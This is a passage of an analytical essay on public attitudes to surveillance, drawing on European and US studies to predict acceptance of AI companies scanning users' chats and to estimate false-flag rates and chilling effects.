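The SurPRISE project gave people more time to think. The European Union funded it for three years from February 2012 to re-examine the relation between privacy and security, according to its *Final publishable summary report*. About 2,000 people attended its 12 citizen summits in nine countries, where they discussed smart cameras, which pick out suspicious behaviour automatically, smartphone location tracking, and deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of internet traffic as it passes through a network. Deep packet inspection is the closest of the three to what AI companies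 do, since it also goes through everybody's words to find a few dangerous people.

*Beyond the security paradox*, by Pavone, Ball and colleagues, derives ten criteria for an acceptable security policy from what participants said. One is that surveillance should target particular people on reasonable evidence and not cover everyone. Another is that governments should combine it with social measures against the causes of insecurity. These criteria are more like conditions than terms of a trade, because they have to hold however much security is on offer, whereas in a pure trade-off enough extra security makes up for any loss of privacy. The participants might not have kept to their conditions in the week after a bombing, and people who give up a day to discuss surveillance probably care about it more than most.

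Surveillance might reduce people's sense of both privacy and security. Degli Esposti and Santiago Gómez (2015), in *Acceptable Surveillance-Orientated Security Technologies*, point out that cameras and the inspection of internet traffic bring risks of error, abuse and discrimination, and can leave the people they are meant to protect feeling more exposed. People who feel this way face no trade-off, because less monitoring would give them more privacy and make them feel safer.

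### Whether people choose a point between the two

PRISMS, another European project, surveyed 27,000 people in 27 member states, according to CORDIS's *Tools to reconcile European attitudes towards security and surveillance technologies*, a summary on the EU's website for research results. *Privacy and Security Perceptions of European Citizens* reports that respondents considered both privacy and security important, and that how much they valued one had no significant correlation with how much they valued the other. If people saw the two as opposite ends of a line, one might expect those who care most about security to care least about privacy.

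This result refutes only a strong version of the trade-off model, although the PRISMS researchers presented it as evidence against the model. In the algebra, f and p can vary independently, but a person with high values of both still has to choose. Similarly, people who care a great deal about both their income and their free time still have to decide how many hours to work. The result does show that the public doesn't divide neatly into a privacy camp and a security camp.

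PRISMS also gave its respondents eight short stories about surveillance. *Surveillance, Privacy and Security*, a book on citizens' views, singles out two that drew extreme responses, one about an internet provider that sells its customers' data and one about surveillance of a crowd. Stories like these differ in several ways, including who collects the data, why, and who profits, so comparing them can't show which differences affected the responses.

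A third project, PACT, asked people in 27 EU countries to choose between alternatives for train travel, health records and internet use. *Public Perception of Security and Privacy* (Patil, Patruni and colleagues, 2015) describes the whole survey, which collected more than 26,000 responses in the autumn of 2013. The internet part is the most useful here because it concerned a private company that holds people's data. *Public preferences for internet surveillance, data retention and privacy enhancing services* (Potoglou, Dunkerley and colleagues, 2017) reports the choices of 16,463 people. Each person saw five cards, each with two imaginary internet providers, and picked one provider or neither on each card. The providers differed in what they stored, for how long, who could see it, when the police could watch customers continuously, what help they gave with privacy, and the monthly price.

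The researchers fitted a multinomial logit model, which gives every feature a coefficient. Adding up a provider's coefficients gives its total attractiveness, V. Leaving aside people who choose neither, the probability of choosing provider 1 over provider 2 is

P(1) = e^V(1) / (e^V(1) + e^V(2)).

The table applies this formula to pairs of providers that differ in only one feature. The percentages are EU averages calculated from the published coefficients.

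| Provider's feature | Alternative | Coefficient | Would choose the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores which websites customers visit | Stores nothing | −0.333 | 42% |
| Stores everything, including what customers write | Stores nothing | −0.847 | 30% |
| Keeps data for five years | Keeps data for one month | −0.466 | 39% |
| May share data with the country's own police | Shares with nobody | −0.144 | 46% |
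| May share data with police worldwide | Shares with nobody | −0.644 | 34% |
| Actively hides customers' internet use from others | Offers no privacy service | +0.819 | 69% |

People did let one feature make up for another. A provider that stored everything but hid its customers' activity from outsiders would have a combined coefficient of −0.028, making it almost as appealing as one that stored nothing and offered no privacy service. The second premise requires this kind of weighing, though respondents were mostly weighing one kind of privacy against another. No provider on the cards offered fewer attacks or less fraud, so the experiment measured how much surveillance reduced a provider's appeal without stating any security benefit. Some respondents seem to have assumed a benefit, since they slightly preferred a provider that let the police watch its customers with a warrant to one that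 never did.

A choice experiment shows that people can make consistent choices when they have to, but not that they think in trade-offs unprompted. Pavone and Degli Esposti's focus groups didn't require such choices, so the two findings are compatible. The averages also hide large differences between countries. Potoglou and colleagues found that Finns objected to data storage more than other Europeans did, while Lithuanians preferred providers that stored some data to those that stored none. The fieldwork began in August 2013, two months after the first Snowden disclosures, which may have made people more wary than usual.

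### Whether fear moves the point

The best-known test of the third premise is Davis and Silver's *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004). Interviewers telephoned 1,488 Americans between November 2001 and January 2002, when fear of terrorism in the country was near its highest, and asked them to choose between protecting a civil liberty and gaining security on a series of issues. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) reports that 84% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack, but 66% opposed government monitoring of telephone and e-mail conversations, and 77% opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant. However, 54% supported a national identity card, and 71% thought that belonging to a terrorist organisation should be a crime.

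People who felt more threatened were less protective of civil liberties, as the model predicts. But Davis and Silver also found that people with little trust in the government were unwilling to trade civil liberties for security, however threatened they felt. In a later model of the same data, people who were not worried about another attack and never trusted the government chose the civil-liberties answer 67% to 72% of the time. Among people who felt threatened and always trusted the government, the figure was 46% to 50%.

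These findings are correlations, and someone who already favours tough measures may come to see the danger as greater in order to justify them. The evidence that threat and trust have a combined effect is also weaker than the evidence for their separate effects, because the later model explained about 20% of the variation in people's answers with or without the combined effect. The link between fear of an attack and support for civil liberties weakened with time. In Davis and Silver's panel study *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs*, which followed the same people until 2004, the correlation was −0.24 in late 2001 but only −0.13 some two years after the attacks.

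The interviewers also tested how firmly people held their positions by giving them a counterargument. Of those who opposed detaining suspected non-citizens indefinitely, 43% moved towards accepting it when asked to suppose that it would prevent crimes. Of those who supported it, 42% moved towards opposing it when asked to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time. Opponents of racial profiling were much harder to persuade, and 70% didn't move at all. Most people therefore seem willing to trade some liberties for security but not others, so their views are hard to place on a single scale from privacy to security.

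Experiments give better evidence that threat increases support for surveillance. Ziller and Helbling (2021) ran one in Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Spain in 2019. All respondents read that governing politicians wanted stricter surveillance laws, including a system that would combine data from communications, video and facial recognition. A random half also read how many terrorist attacks and deaths their country had recently suffered. This reminder raised support for the laws by between 0.26 and 0.48 standard deviations, depending on the country. (The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread, and researchers usually call an effect below 0.2 small.) The reminder caused the increase, but the experiment measured only how a sentence affected answers given moments later.

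Support for surveillance also depends on the kind of attack. *Considered effective?* (Trüdinger and Ziller, 2022) reports an experiment that varied descriptions of terrorist attacks. Support was higher when an attack killed people than when it injured them, and higher when the victims were civilians than when they were politicians. The timing and method of the attack made no significant difference. Snider and colleagues (2025) found that cyberattacks raised support for surveillance only when they were lethal. AI companies may therefore struggle to justify monitoring by citing the fraud and hacking they stop, since most of the organised misuse they report doesn't kill anyone.

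Garcia and Geva (2016), in *Security Versus Liberty in the Context of Counterterrorism*, randomly varied how great the terrorist threat was, how invasive the government's response was, and whether the terrorism was transnational or domestic. A greater threat made people more willing to give up civil liberties only when the terrorism was transnational and they believed the policy would work. For domestic terrorism, neither the level of threat nor the effectiveness of the policy made a difference. If this holds generally, fear of a shooting by a local man won't do much to increase support for scanning chats.

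### Suspects or everyone

*Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands* (Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent experiment comparing threat with other features of surveillance. In February 2024, 1,423 Dutch adults each read six short cases and rated how acceptable each one was from 1 to 7. In one case, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD has signs that someone is planning a terrorist attack on a Dutch target. It systematically collects air passenger data on a few residents of the Netherlands and keeps all the data. The researchers varied six features of the cases, and the table gives the estimated effect of changing one feature while holding the others constant.

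| Change in the case | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Terrorism instead of disinformation | +0.77 |
| Terrorism instead of theft of trade secrets | +0.72 |
| Terrorism instead of a cyberattack on the electricity network | +0.44 |
| A few Dutch residents instead of thousands | +0.36 |
| Keeping only useful data instead of everything | +0.33 |
| Data from a foreign service instead of hacking a device | +0.16 |
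| Collecting data once instead of systematically | +0.08 |
| Passenger data instead of people's communications | +0.05 (not significant) |

The type of threat had by far the largest effect on acceptance. Changing it from disinformation to terrorism raised ratings by more than the combined 0.69 points gained from cutting the number of Dutch people affected from thousands to a few and deleting the useless data. The average rating was 5.19, well above the neutral 4, and the researchers' coefficients imply that a case combining the least popular version of every feature would still have averaged about 4.35. These ratings are much more favourable than the results of the polls on government monitoring. Oomens and colleagues suggest that a concrete case with a stated purpose provokes less resistance than an abstract question about surveillance, but they also note that the Dutch trust their institutions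 more than people in many other countries do. Arsenault, Kreps and colleagues found in *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies* (2024) that support for surveillance varies considerably between countries, so acceptance may well differ elsewhere.

Restricting surveillance to suspects raised support in Ziller and Helbling's experiment too. Support was 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations higher among respondents who read that the new laws would affect only potential criminals than among those who read nothing about who would be affected. Reading that the laws would affect the whole population made almost no difference, perhaps because people already assumed that a system of cameras and facial recognition would cover everyone.

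Ziller and Helbling also expected a reminder of terrorism to make people more tolerant of mass surveillance in particular. In all four countries, the reminder raised support for surveillance in general but didn't change how people compared watching suspects with watching everybody. A company therefore can't count on another terrorist attack to make scanning everyone more popular relative to scanning only suspects.

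Targeting might be popular because respondents don't expect to be targets. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron observed in 2003 that what people call a balance between liberty and security is often a transfer, in which some people lose liberty so that others can be safer. The algebra above leaves this out, because it assumes that the same person loses privacy and gains security. The Dutch results suggest that some people do think about others. Respondents who worried more about other people's privacy rated the cases lower, by 0.22 for each point of worry on a five-point scale, while worry about their own privacy had no significant effect.

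Some features of surveillance had little or inconsistent effect on support. Oomens and colleagues found that the type of data made no significant difference on average, even though one type revealed people's motives and beliefs and another only where they had flown. The method of collection mattered slightly, and people ranked the methods differently depending on the type of data. The origin of the people under surveillance made a clear difference only in cases about trade secrets, where respondents were more willing to accept collecting data on people from outside the EU. Doubts about data security had a stronger effect. When Ziller and Helbling's respondents read that experts had found the stored data vulnerable to theft, support fell by 0.19 to 0.37 standard deviations, enough to cancel most or all of the gain from targeting.

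### Effectiveness and trust

In the algebra, monitoring that doesn't work has no benefit at any level of fear. The evidence mostly supports this, but it is weaker than the evidence on threat. In Garcia and Geva's experiment, threat increased acceptance only among people who expected the policy to prevent attacks. The researchers varied the threat but only measured this expectation, so the difference may be due to something else about those people. Someone who likes strong policing, for example, will tend both to support a surveillance law and to expect it to work. Trüdinger and Ziller argue that belief in a policy's effectiveness increases support for it, but that people judge effectiveness partly by how much they fear terrorism and how much they fear for their civil liberties. If so, people don't judge effectiveness independently of their fears, and a person who is worried about losing her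 rights may decide for that reason that the policy doesn't work.

In the Dutch study, each additional point of trust in the AIVD's competence, on a five-point scale, went with a rating 0.38 higher. A two-point difference in trust was therefore associated with about as large a difference in ratings as the one between terrorism and disinformation. Trust in public institutions generally also went with higher ratings. Together, respondents' attitudes explained 13% of the variation in ratings, and the details of the cases explained 6%. These results also leave the cause unclear, because a questionnaire can't assign trust at random. Trust may make people accept surveillance, or both may come from a more general sense that the authorities are on their side.

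Once the analysis took competence into account, trust in the service's integrity and trust in its oversight no longer made a significant difference. Oomens and colleagues suggest that people who believe an agency follows the rules may still dislike the rules. This could also be because the different kinds of trust were strongly correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate, or because every respondent had just read that the law regulates the AIVD and that other bodies supervise it. The result provides little evidence about what would happen without supervision. Experiments that vary the supervision itself could test that.

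Research on trust in government may also be a poor guide to trust in AI companies, which are not accountable to voters and have commercial reasons to collect data. People could believe a company is very good at finding dangerous users and still not want it to monitor users.

### Predictions for AI monitoring

None of these studies included questions about AI companies, so any conclusions about provider monitoring are inferences. Researchers could test the resulting predictions with the same methods.

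In a factorial vignette study of flagged chats, the type of suspected misuse should affect approval more than any other detail. Approval should be clearly higher when the user is suspected of planning a killing than when the user is suspected of spreading election disinformation or reselling access to the chatbot. This prediction is wrong if people rate the cases about equally, or if they care more about how long the company stores the chat. The same vignettes could also test a prediction suggested by the studies of lethal attacks, that people will support scanning much more to catch a hack that endangers hospital patients than one that steals money.

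Support should be higher when a description says that staff read only chats flagged for planned violence than when it leaves out who is affected. Adding that software scans everyone's chats should hardly lower support. This second prediction could easily be wrong, because Ziller and Helbling's respondents were reading about what already sounded like mass surveillance, whereas many chatbot users don't know that anyone scans their chats. If telling people about the scanning lowers support by 0.2 standard deviations or more, the European result doesn't apply to chatbot monitoring.

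People who value privacy highly are probably no less concerned about AI misuse than anyone else, since PRISMS found the same pattern for security in general. If chatbot users who value privacy more turned out to be much less concerned about misuse, that would mean AI monitoring, unlike older kinds of surveillance, divides people into those who want privacy and those who want security.

Belief that monitoring works should increase support for it. Researchers could test this by showing a random half of respondents evidence that scanning had uncovered real plots, and the other half evidence that it had uncovered almost none. If support was the same in both halves, the correlations between perceived effectiveness and support would probably exist because people who already approve of monitoring come to believe that it works.

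After an attack planned with a chatbot, support for scanning should rise mostly among people who already trust the company. An equal rise among those who distrust it would count against Davis and Silver's finding that low trust keeps people from trading privacy for security. If the attacker is a local person with no foreign links, as in many school shootings, Garcia and Geva's results imply that support won't rise, while the experiments on lethal attacks suggest that it will. Pollsters could settle this by asking the same question regularly, so that they have answers from before the next such attack.

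## False alarms and self-censorship

People who believe that monitoring works tend to support it, but a detector can find most of the dangerous users and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Monitoring also harms people who have done nothing wrong, because some are falsely flagged and others avoid lawful subjects for fear of being flagged.

### Why most flags are false

As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack in a given year. An automated detector flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That gives 900 true flags and about a million false ones, so roughly one flagged user in 1,100 is planning an attack. Most flags are false because innocent users outnumber planners by about a million to one.

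Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they uphold 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, the company now considers about 10,800 people dangerous. Of these, 810, or about one in thirteen, are planners. The company has missed the other 190 planners.

The odds that someone who has passed both stages is a planner are

odds = (P / N) × (s / f) × (r / q),

where P is the number of planners and N the number of other users, s and f are the shares of each group that the detector flags, and r and q are the shares of true and false flags that reviewers pass on. In the example this is (1 / 999,999) × 900 × 90, or about 0.081, which means one planner for every twelve innocent people. The table changes the assumptions.

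| Assumption | Planners passed on | Innocent people passed on | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Detector catches every planner | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% of others | 810 | 100,000 | 0.8% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% of others | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Reviewers pass on 0.1% of false flags | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 users are planning attacks | 8,100 | 10,000 | 45% |
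| 100 users are planning attacks | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Stricter detector: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 450 | 1,000 | 31% |

Catching more planners hardly changes the share, because a detector that already finds 90% has little room to improve. Reducing false flags helps much more, but a company that does this by setting a stricter threshold misses more real plots. Adding another stage of checking, such as OpenAI's in-depth investigations, has the same trade-off. If investigators in the example kept 90% of the planners and 5% of the innocent people, 59% of the remaining cases would be real, but the company would by then have missed 271 of the original 1,000 planners.

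How often a flag is correct depends partly on how common the harm is, which the company can't control. If a million of the billion users were fraudsters, about 47% of the same detector's flags would be correct before any human review. In experiments, people supported surveillance more when the threat was terrorism or a lethal attack, which are much rarer than fraud. People may therefore be most willing to accept scanning for the kinds of misuse where flags are least reliable.

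The example also understates the company's problem in two ways. First, it applies the 0.1% error rate once per user, whereas a real detector scores every conversation. If errors were independent, someone who has 100 conversations a year would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, and about 95 million innocent people would be flagged. In practice the errors would probably cluster among people who often write about violence, so fewer people would be flagged, but some of them many times. Second, the reviewers' job is harder than the example suggests, because every harmless conversation they see is one the detector has already misclassified.

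### Which error rates are public

OpenAI's account of its process doesn't include error rates for its flags, bans or police reports. The number of bans Anthropic reverses on appeal doesn't give an error rate either, because it excludes wrongly banned users who never appealed and users who were flagged but cleared after a reviewer read their chats.

Anthropic researchers reported in January 2026 that an improved version of the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The 0.1% in the example is therefore not absurd, although blocking a request differs from flagging a chat for a person to read. Looking for known files is far more reliable than detecting planned violence, which requires guessing what a person intends from what he writes. When Apple planned in 2021 to compare users' photos with a database of known child abuse images, a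 plan it later dropped, it estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

Even the reports about images that reach the police are often wrong. In 2020, Ireland received 4,192 reports of suspected child abuse material through the American clearing house. The police confirmed about a fifth of them as child abuse material, according to police figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published in 2022. That figure can't be applied to chatbots, but it shows that a legal duty to report and a clearing house to handle the reports don't guarantee that most of them are right.

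### What a false alarm costs

In the example, for every planner the company identifies, reviewers read the chats of about 1,200 innocent people and pass on the names of twelve. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how bad it is to have one's chats read or one's name passed on. A defender of scanning can fairly argue that stopping a massacre justifies some loss of privacy for 1,200 people. But many people who plan an attack never carry it out, so the number of innocent people affected for each attack prevented is higher, perhaps much higher.

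Most wrongly flagged people will never find out, but many would say they had lost something. In DuckDuckGo's survey, about a third of AI users, and 56% of those who called themselves enthusiasts, had told a chatbot something they keep from other people. A woman who writes that she sometimes imagines killing her violent husband may be telling a chatbot because she can't bear for any person to know. A reviewer who reads her message takes away that privacy, even if they correctly decide that she is harmless and close the case.

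Losing an account is a more visible harm, and one that is growing as people depend more on chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), about half of US adults use chatbots, including roughly one in four who use them daily. A banned user can lose months of work, and may find it hard to start again if the company also looks for their other accounts.

The journalist Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times in 2022 how the harms of a false alarm can build on each other. A father in San Francisco had photographed his small son's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos, and the company closed his account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts, family photos and phone number. The police searched his data and decided that he had committed no crime, but the investigator couldn't tell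 him because his phone and email no longer worked. Google refused to restore the account even after the police cleared him.

A police visit can be much worse than this. About a fifth of the people shot and killed by police in the United States since 2015 showed signs of mental illness, according to The Washington Post's count. Someone in a psychotic episode may well write things that look like a threat, and is also among the people most endangered by armed officers at the door.

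Studies of other text classifiers suggest that monitoring would wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that hate speech detectors trained on widely used data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its writer was a Black American. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text, which on average mislabelled 61% of essays by non-native speakers of English as AI-written, but almost none of those by American schoolchildren. These tools were older and simpler, and they weren't looking for planned violence. Still, people who write in a dialect or a second language have some reason to expect to be wrongly flagged more often than others, as do crime novelists and people who use a chatbot to talk about abuse.

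### Whether knowing the error rate would change support

In Ziller and Helbling's European experiment, reminding people that stored data could be stolen lowered their support for surveillance, so reminding them that most flags are false might do the same. But the effect would depend on whether people understood the statistic they were given. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard for the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Eleven gave the right answer, about 2%, while the most common answer was 95%.

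If doctors make this mistake, a user who reads that a detector is "99.9% accurate" on innocent people will probably assume that nearly everyone it flags is guilty. A company could therefore publish a correct error rate and still leave the public with the wrong idea. A survey could test this by describing the same invented system in two ways. It would tell a random half of respondents that the system is right about 99.9% of innocent users, and the other half that for every planner the company helps to identify, it also passes on the names of twelve innocent people. If support was much lower in the second half, approval of monitoring described only by its accuracy would be weak evidence of public acceptance.

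### Self-censorship after the Snowden disclosures

Self-censorship, also called a chilling effect, means avoiding lawful speech or searches because one may be watched. It could affect many more people than false flags do, since users only have to think that someone might review their conversations. It is hard to measure because researchers have to count things that people didn't write or look up.

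The Snowden disclosures of June 2013 gave them a chance to try. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used a list of terrorism-related keywords from the US Department of Homeland Security to choose 48 English Wikipedia articles, such as those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, some 81 million in all. The method, an interrupted time series, fits a line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

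views in month t = β0 + β1 × t + β2 × after + β3 × (months since June 2013) + error.

β0 is the starting level, and β1 is the monthly growth before the disclosures. "After" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so β2 measures any sudden jump or drop. β3 measures any change in monthly growth.

Views dropped suddenly by over 30%, or just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. The trend also reversed, from about 41,000 more views each month to about 26,000 fewer. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time, so Penney attributes only the remaining 10 percentage points to surveillance. Even this is uncertain, because the published standard error implies a range of roughly 13% to 35% for the sudden drop, and at the low end the general dip could explain all of it.

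Penney answers such doubts mainly by comparing the terrorism articles with other articles. Views of the 30 terrorism articles that raters considered most sensitive dropped by 26%, while views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, dropped by only 2%. Wikipedia's most popular articles showed no significant drop. The comparison with articles about security agencies is less clear. After Penney removed two articles with extreme months, their views dropped by 19%, which was not statistically significant but is not far from 26%. When he corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the gap widened, with drops of 25% for the terrorism articles and 7% for the security agency articles.

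The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 is another possible cause of the drop in views. It probably led people to read articles about terrorism shortly before the disclosures, and their interest would have faded by June even without Snowden. A comparison with articles about bridges can't rule this out, because a bombing doesn't make people read about bridges. However, views were still falling in the summer of 2014, which partly counters this explanation, since a burst of curiosity should fade within weeks.

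*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared Google search volumes for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after June 2013, using people's ratings of how sensitive each term was. Penney cites the result as a 5% fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms. Another version of the paper gives a fall of roughly 10% for terms that raters thought could get someone into trouble with the government. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, accepted that the decrease was real but called it a wild exaggeration to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, because the decrease was slight.

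Sources also disagree about how long the effect lasted. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* describes the dip in Google searches as short-lived, while the Wikipedia data suggest a decline that lasted at least 14 months. Some people may also have looked things up elsewhere. Searches on DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, increased from June 2013, according to a 2020 study by Rosso and colleagues summarised in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026). People who switch to a more private service are avoiding surveillance but not censoring themselves, although having to change search engines to read about terrorism without being watched is still a burden.

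### Experiments on speaking and searching

Experiments avoid most of these problems because they randomly assign who is reminded of surveillance. Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) showed some participants a notice that the National Security Agency monitors online activity. All participants then read an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and said how willing they would be to give their opinion on it. The notice's effect depended on whether participants thought others disagreed with them and whether they considered surveillance justified. Those who had seen the notice and supported surveillance were the most likely to keep a minority opinion to themselves. This suggests that people's acceptance of monitoring doesn't show that it does no harm. But the study measured only what people said they would do on one political topic, and a result that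 depends on a combination of factors should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The best recent evidence comes from a six-week study in Switzerland in 2023. Festic and colleagues sent 827 internet users a news article every three days, 19 in all, on a sensitive topic such as online dating or health apps. Each time, there was a randomized 70% chance that the article and its notification would mention the collection of people's data. For example, one control article was about new abortion bans in US states, while the other version was about women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that their data could be used against them. The researchers could then compare the same person across different days.

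After reading about data collection, people were less comfortable sharing their opinion on the topic, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to search for information on it (an odds ratio of 0.87) and to answer a personal question about it (0.77). An odds ratio of 0.87 means that if 60% of people would normally be willing to search, about 57% would be after reading about data collection. The effects were small and varied from person to person. Some people became more comfortable, perhaps because they resented the idea of being watched.

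Festic and colleagues argue that the real effect is probably larger, since their participants trusted the university and already lived with constant data collection. They cite later focus groups, in which people said they held back more in everyday life. The treatment was indeed weak, raising people's sense of being watched only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5. But the articles may have differed in more than the mention of data, because a story about women who fear prosecution could make abortion itself seem a riskier subject. People who happened to get more reminders over the six weeks were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable overall with sharing opinions or personal details, which fits a reaction that mostly wears off.

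Other studies found little or no effect. Festic and colleagues list an experiment with 500 Austrian students in which teaching them how companies collect data did not significantly change their behaviour. Another study examined more than seven million comments on German Facebook pages before and after a law against online hate speech, and found a slight rise in deleted comments but no other sign of self-censorship. Surveys tend to find more self-censorship. In a 2020 Swiss survey, 20% to 45% of internet users said they held back in various online activities. However, people asked directly may overstate how careful they are, and those who say they avoid a topic may do so for other reasons.

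It is also unclear who holds back most. Women and young people seemed more affected by hypothetical scenarios in a survey of more than 1,200 US internet users, which Penney describes in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017). The Swiss experiment found no consistent difference by gender, age or education in how people reacted to the reminders. Women and older people were less comfortable to begin with, and this can easily look like a stronger reaction in a survey that questions people only once.

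### What chatbot users do

Research on chatbot users is still mostly descriptive. For *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh collected about 2.5 million posts written between December 2022 and July 2024 on the largest Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They trained a classifier to find the 1.2% that were about security and privacy. Some users limited what they told the chatbot, some thought the convenience was worth the risk, and others felt that sharing their data was inevitable. The study does not show how many people held back, or whether they had in mind a safety reviewer, a data leak or the training of the next model. People who post about privacy on Reddit are also unlikely to be typical of chatbot users.

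The number of people who confide in chatbots is weak evidence that monitoring deters hardly anyone, because many users don't know that staff can read their chats. The studies of search and Wikipedia suggest that people look up sensitive topics modestly less on average when monitoring is in the news, and the Swiss experiment suggests that some of this drop would fade. Habit and need might reduce it further. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) starts from theories which imply that people who feel they need to be online, or that others expect it of them, should be less likely to hold back.

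There are also reasons to expect a stronger effect than in 2013. A long conversation reveals more than a search for "dirty bomb" because it shows what someone thinks about the topic, and a company's reviewers are easier to picture as an audience than an intelligence agency collecting everyone's data. Even if the average effect is small, it could be large for a few people. A man who has violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them is unusually likely to be falsely flagged, and may also benefit more than most from telling someone. If he learns about the reviewers and stops writing, the company will record one fewer false alarm, and its error rate will look slightly better.

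## Monitoring by companies rather than the state

Nearly all the research on why people accept surveillance concerns governments. Applying it to AI companies assumes that people trust a company about as much as they trust the state, consider a chat about as private as a phone record, find the company about as hard to leave, and expect about as much harm from it. If all of this were true, replacing the intelligence service in the Dutch vignettes with OpenAI would hardly change the ratings. If people trust the company less than the state, they should approve less of its monitoring, though being able to leave easily should make them approve more.

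### Trust in companies and governments

Europeans worry slightly more about businesses accessing their private messages without their knowledge or permission than about their own governments doing so. *Encryption and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026), a paper from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports this finding from a survey of 26,453 people in November 2025.

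| Share concerned about access by | Businesses | Own government | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU average | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Sweden | 32% | 10% | 11% |
| Finland | 40% | 23% | 18% |
| Netherlands | 41% | 28% | 23% |
| Spain | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Poland | 60% | 62% | 58% |
| Hungary | 35% | 41% | 35% |

In 21 of the 27 countries, more people worried about businesses than about their government. More people worried about their government in Czechia, Hungary, Malta, Poland and Slovakia, and Italians worried about both equally. Swedes are therefore probably less willing to accept monitoring by a company than findings about state surveillance suggest, and Hungarians may be more willing. The Dutch also worry much more about businesses than about the state, so their high ratings of their intelligence service are weak evidence of what they would think of OpenAI. These inferences are uncertain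 because respondents could have taken "businesses" to mean advertisers as easily as the owner of the app, and people may mind access less when a company has told them about it.

Americans distrust both companies and the government. In the Pew Research Center's 2023 survey, 81% were concerned about how companies use the data they collect, compared with 71% for the government. More recent survey questions are about AI in general. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten adults are not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly, and that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate it, up from 62% in 2024. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults, 76% said businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI, and 74% said the government does too little to regulate it. The AI figures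 are only indirect evidence about data, because someone can doubt that a company will develop AI responsibly and still trust it to keep their data safe.

The most direct recent comparison is a survey by DuckDuckGo, which has a commercial interest in the result. In it, 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, and 12% trusted the US government as much. But more people had no trust at all in the government (48%) than in the companies (39%), the opposite order from Pew's. If trust affects approval of monitoring by AI companies as much as it did for the Dutch intelligence service, trust this low should reduce that approval considerably.

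### How private a chat is

Much of the American debate after 2013 was about records of who called whom, whereas a chat contains everything the user wrote. In the European choice experiment on internet providers, people objected more to a provider that stored what customers write than to one that stored only the addresses of the websites they visited. This suggests that people would object more to scanning chats than to collecting phone records. The Dutch vignettes are evidence against this, since ratings were almost the same for people's communications as for their flight data.

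People also use chatbots for very different things. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 42% of US adults use them to search for information, 20% to get medical advice and 4% for companionship. In the Quinnipiac poll, 15% had used AI for personal advice. For most users, a chat is probably about as private as a web search, and for a minority it is closer to a diary. A poll of all adults mostly measures the opinion of people who have little to hide from a reviewer, including the half of adults who don't use chatbots at all.

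A message to a friend differs from both because a person receives it. If a man writes to a friend that he wants to shoot his old manager, the friend can call the police, but if he writes it to a chatbot, no other person knows unless the company looks. Defenders of monitoring can argue that a company reviewer only does what a responsible friend would do. Critics can reply that the man told the chatbot because it wasn't a person, and that he never chose the reviewer as he would choose a friend.

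### Whether users can leave

People can delete a chatbot account but can't opt out of being policed, which should make them more tolerant of monitoring by a company than by the state. Similarly, they accept that a nightclub searches bags at the door but would object if the city searched everyone in the street.

Users cannot easily avoid monitoring by leaving a provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scan conversations, so users who switch between them face much the same treatment. Running a model on one's own computer takes some skill and a good machine, and the model will usually be less capable. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work, and their employer may choose the product. The surveys on resignation also suggest that many people see little point in looking for a more private service.

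If users can easily switch to an unmonitored model, those who stay have consented more meaningfully, but monitoring becomes less effective because people planning attacks have the most reason to leave. A vignette study could test how much the freedom to leave affects acceptance of monitoring by telling a random half of respondents that an equally good chatbot without monitoring is available.

### What a company can do to its users

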